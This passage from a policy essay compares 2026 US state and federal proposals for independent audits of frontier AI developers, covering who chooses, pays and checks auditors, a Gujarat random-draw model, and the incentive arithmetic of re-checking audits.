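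The Center also warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. A developer could then have paid for a lenient audit and used it in court against someone its product had harmed. The version the Assembly committee considered in July 2026 did not include this defence.

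Legal protection for audited companies can be reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count evidence for use in court among the benefits of an audit, and a company that has passed a demanding one deserves some credit for its care. The protection becomes harmful when the audit was unlikely to fail any company. A court should therefore ask what the auditor examined, who chose the auditor, and how many companies that auditor has failed before giving the certificate any weight.

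### The audit laws of 2026

Illinois was the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law resembles California's SB 53 but also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The Assembly committee's analysis lists what the auditor's report must contain, including any material departures from the law, an assessment of the company's internal controls, the methods used, and the auditor's conflicts of interest. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials. The state's attorney general and emergency agency can see the report, while the public gets a summary.

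These audits check whether a developer complies with the law, not whether its safety framework is adequate. A developer with weak tests could therefore still pass, as under SB 53. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few exist for AI.

On 9 September, California's governor signed two laws regulating AI auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must exist by 1 January 2029, and that from that date only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

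At least four earlier California bills would have required audits, but amendments removed the requirement, according to the committee's analysis. Business groups argued that there were no standards and too few auditors. Supporters can reply that nobody will train as an AI auditor or write standards while no one has to buy an audit. Both are right, and each state has dealt with half of the problem. Illinois has created demand for audits but has not said who is qualified to do them. California will set those qualifications, but it will not create much demand.

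OpenAI supported the laws in both states, and Anthropic backed the one in Illinois. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's law because separate state rules might conflict with later national and international standards. Such a conflict could come from the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have circulated but not yet formally introduced. It would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

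The federal draft would go further than Illinois by requiring a large developer to hire a licensed organisation twice a year to assess whether the developer's framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it. The Commerce Department's testing centre would issue the licences, review the results, refer possible violations to the attorney general, and suspend or expel bad auditors. These duties would add a lot of work for a centre that can currently afford a couple of dozen people.

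California may strengthen its rules through the ASSURE Act, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December. The bill would place outside auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Auditors present all year could notice changes that an annual visit would miss. They could also become friendly with the staff, so such a law should probably require them to rotate.

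The main proposals differ most in who chooses the auditor:

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Officials can read the report |
| Draft Great American AI Act | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The federal testing centre |
| Federation of American Scientists | A federal clearinghouse | Industry, through voluntary fees | The clearinghouse |
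| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central pool | Engineers who repeat the measurements |

The Federation's clearinghouse comes closest to the Gujarat system, because developers would neither pick their auditor nor pay it directly. But companies would opt in to the fees, so a developer with something to hide could stay out, whereas Gujarat's factories had to accept an audit by law. Congress could fix this by combining the clearinghouse with a duty like the one in Illinois.

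Anthropic has also suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, in a June 2026 policy framework quoted in the committee's analysis. Under that framework, evaluators could publish their disagreements with a company's risk report, with few limits beyond confidentiality. Other proposals would copy FINRA, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* objects that industry funding raises concerns about conflicts of interest, and notes that such a body might have no guaranteed access to frontier systems. Without that guarantee, a developer could block an audit by refusing access.

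### What the state still has to do

The state has to decide what private auditors look for, however good they become. If developers set the questions, they will tend to choose ones they can answer well, even without meaning to. The FDA reviews the plan for a drug trial because the choice of patients or comparison treatment can settle the result in advance. For AI, officials would have to specify which dangers an audit covers, how hard the auditor must try to elicit dangerous behavior, and which results count as failures. They can take advice from companies and scientists but should make the final decisions themselves.

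The state also has to decide who may audit and to exclude auditors who do it badly. In some industries it does almost nothing else. Stein and colleagues found that in the United States, private bodies test radio devices and judge the results, while the government assesses only those bodies. This arrangement is reasonable when the risk is a faulty radio, but much less so when the test is whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

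Re-checking matters most where auditors have something to gain from leniency. Suppose that softening a report would bring an auditor $500,000 in future business, and that officials re-check one audit in five. If a re-check has a 50 percent chance of exposing a softened report, the auditor has a 10 percent chance of being caught. Softening then pays unless exposure would cost the auditor more than $5 million, since 10 percent of $5 million is $500,000. If better testers raised the chance of exposure in a re-check to 90 percent, a loss of about $2.8 million would be enough to deter softening.

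Private auditors cannot fully replace the state's own testers, because without testers officials have almost no chance of exposing a bad audit, and even a huge penalty then deters nobody. But private auditors can greatly reduce the number of testers the state needs. If five developers each had two AAL-2 audits a year at $1 million apiece, the industry would pay $10 million. Repeating two of the ten audits in full would cost officials about $2 million, a fifth of CAISSI's maximum budget for 2026. Fewer audits would need repeating if auditors were chosen at random and paid from a pool, because they would be less tempted to favor the developers.

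The random draw would need some adjustment for AI. Gujarat's auditors all did similar work, but a team that understands computer networks may know nothing about pathogens, so officials would have to draw from separate lists of specialists. Developers might also object to an auditor who had just worked at a rival. Confidentiality agreements and waiting periods would help, but they would reduce the number of auditors available from lists that are already short.

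Finally, somebody has to act when a developer fails an evaluation. A private auditor can refuse to sign the report or, if its contract allows, publish its findings, but it can't fine the company or take a model off the market. Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests when regulators were about to refuse approval for its new cars. An American regulator can't put the same pressure on a frontier developer today, because no law requires approval before a model is released.
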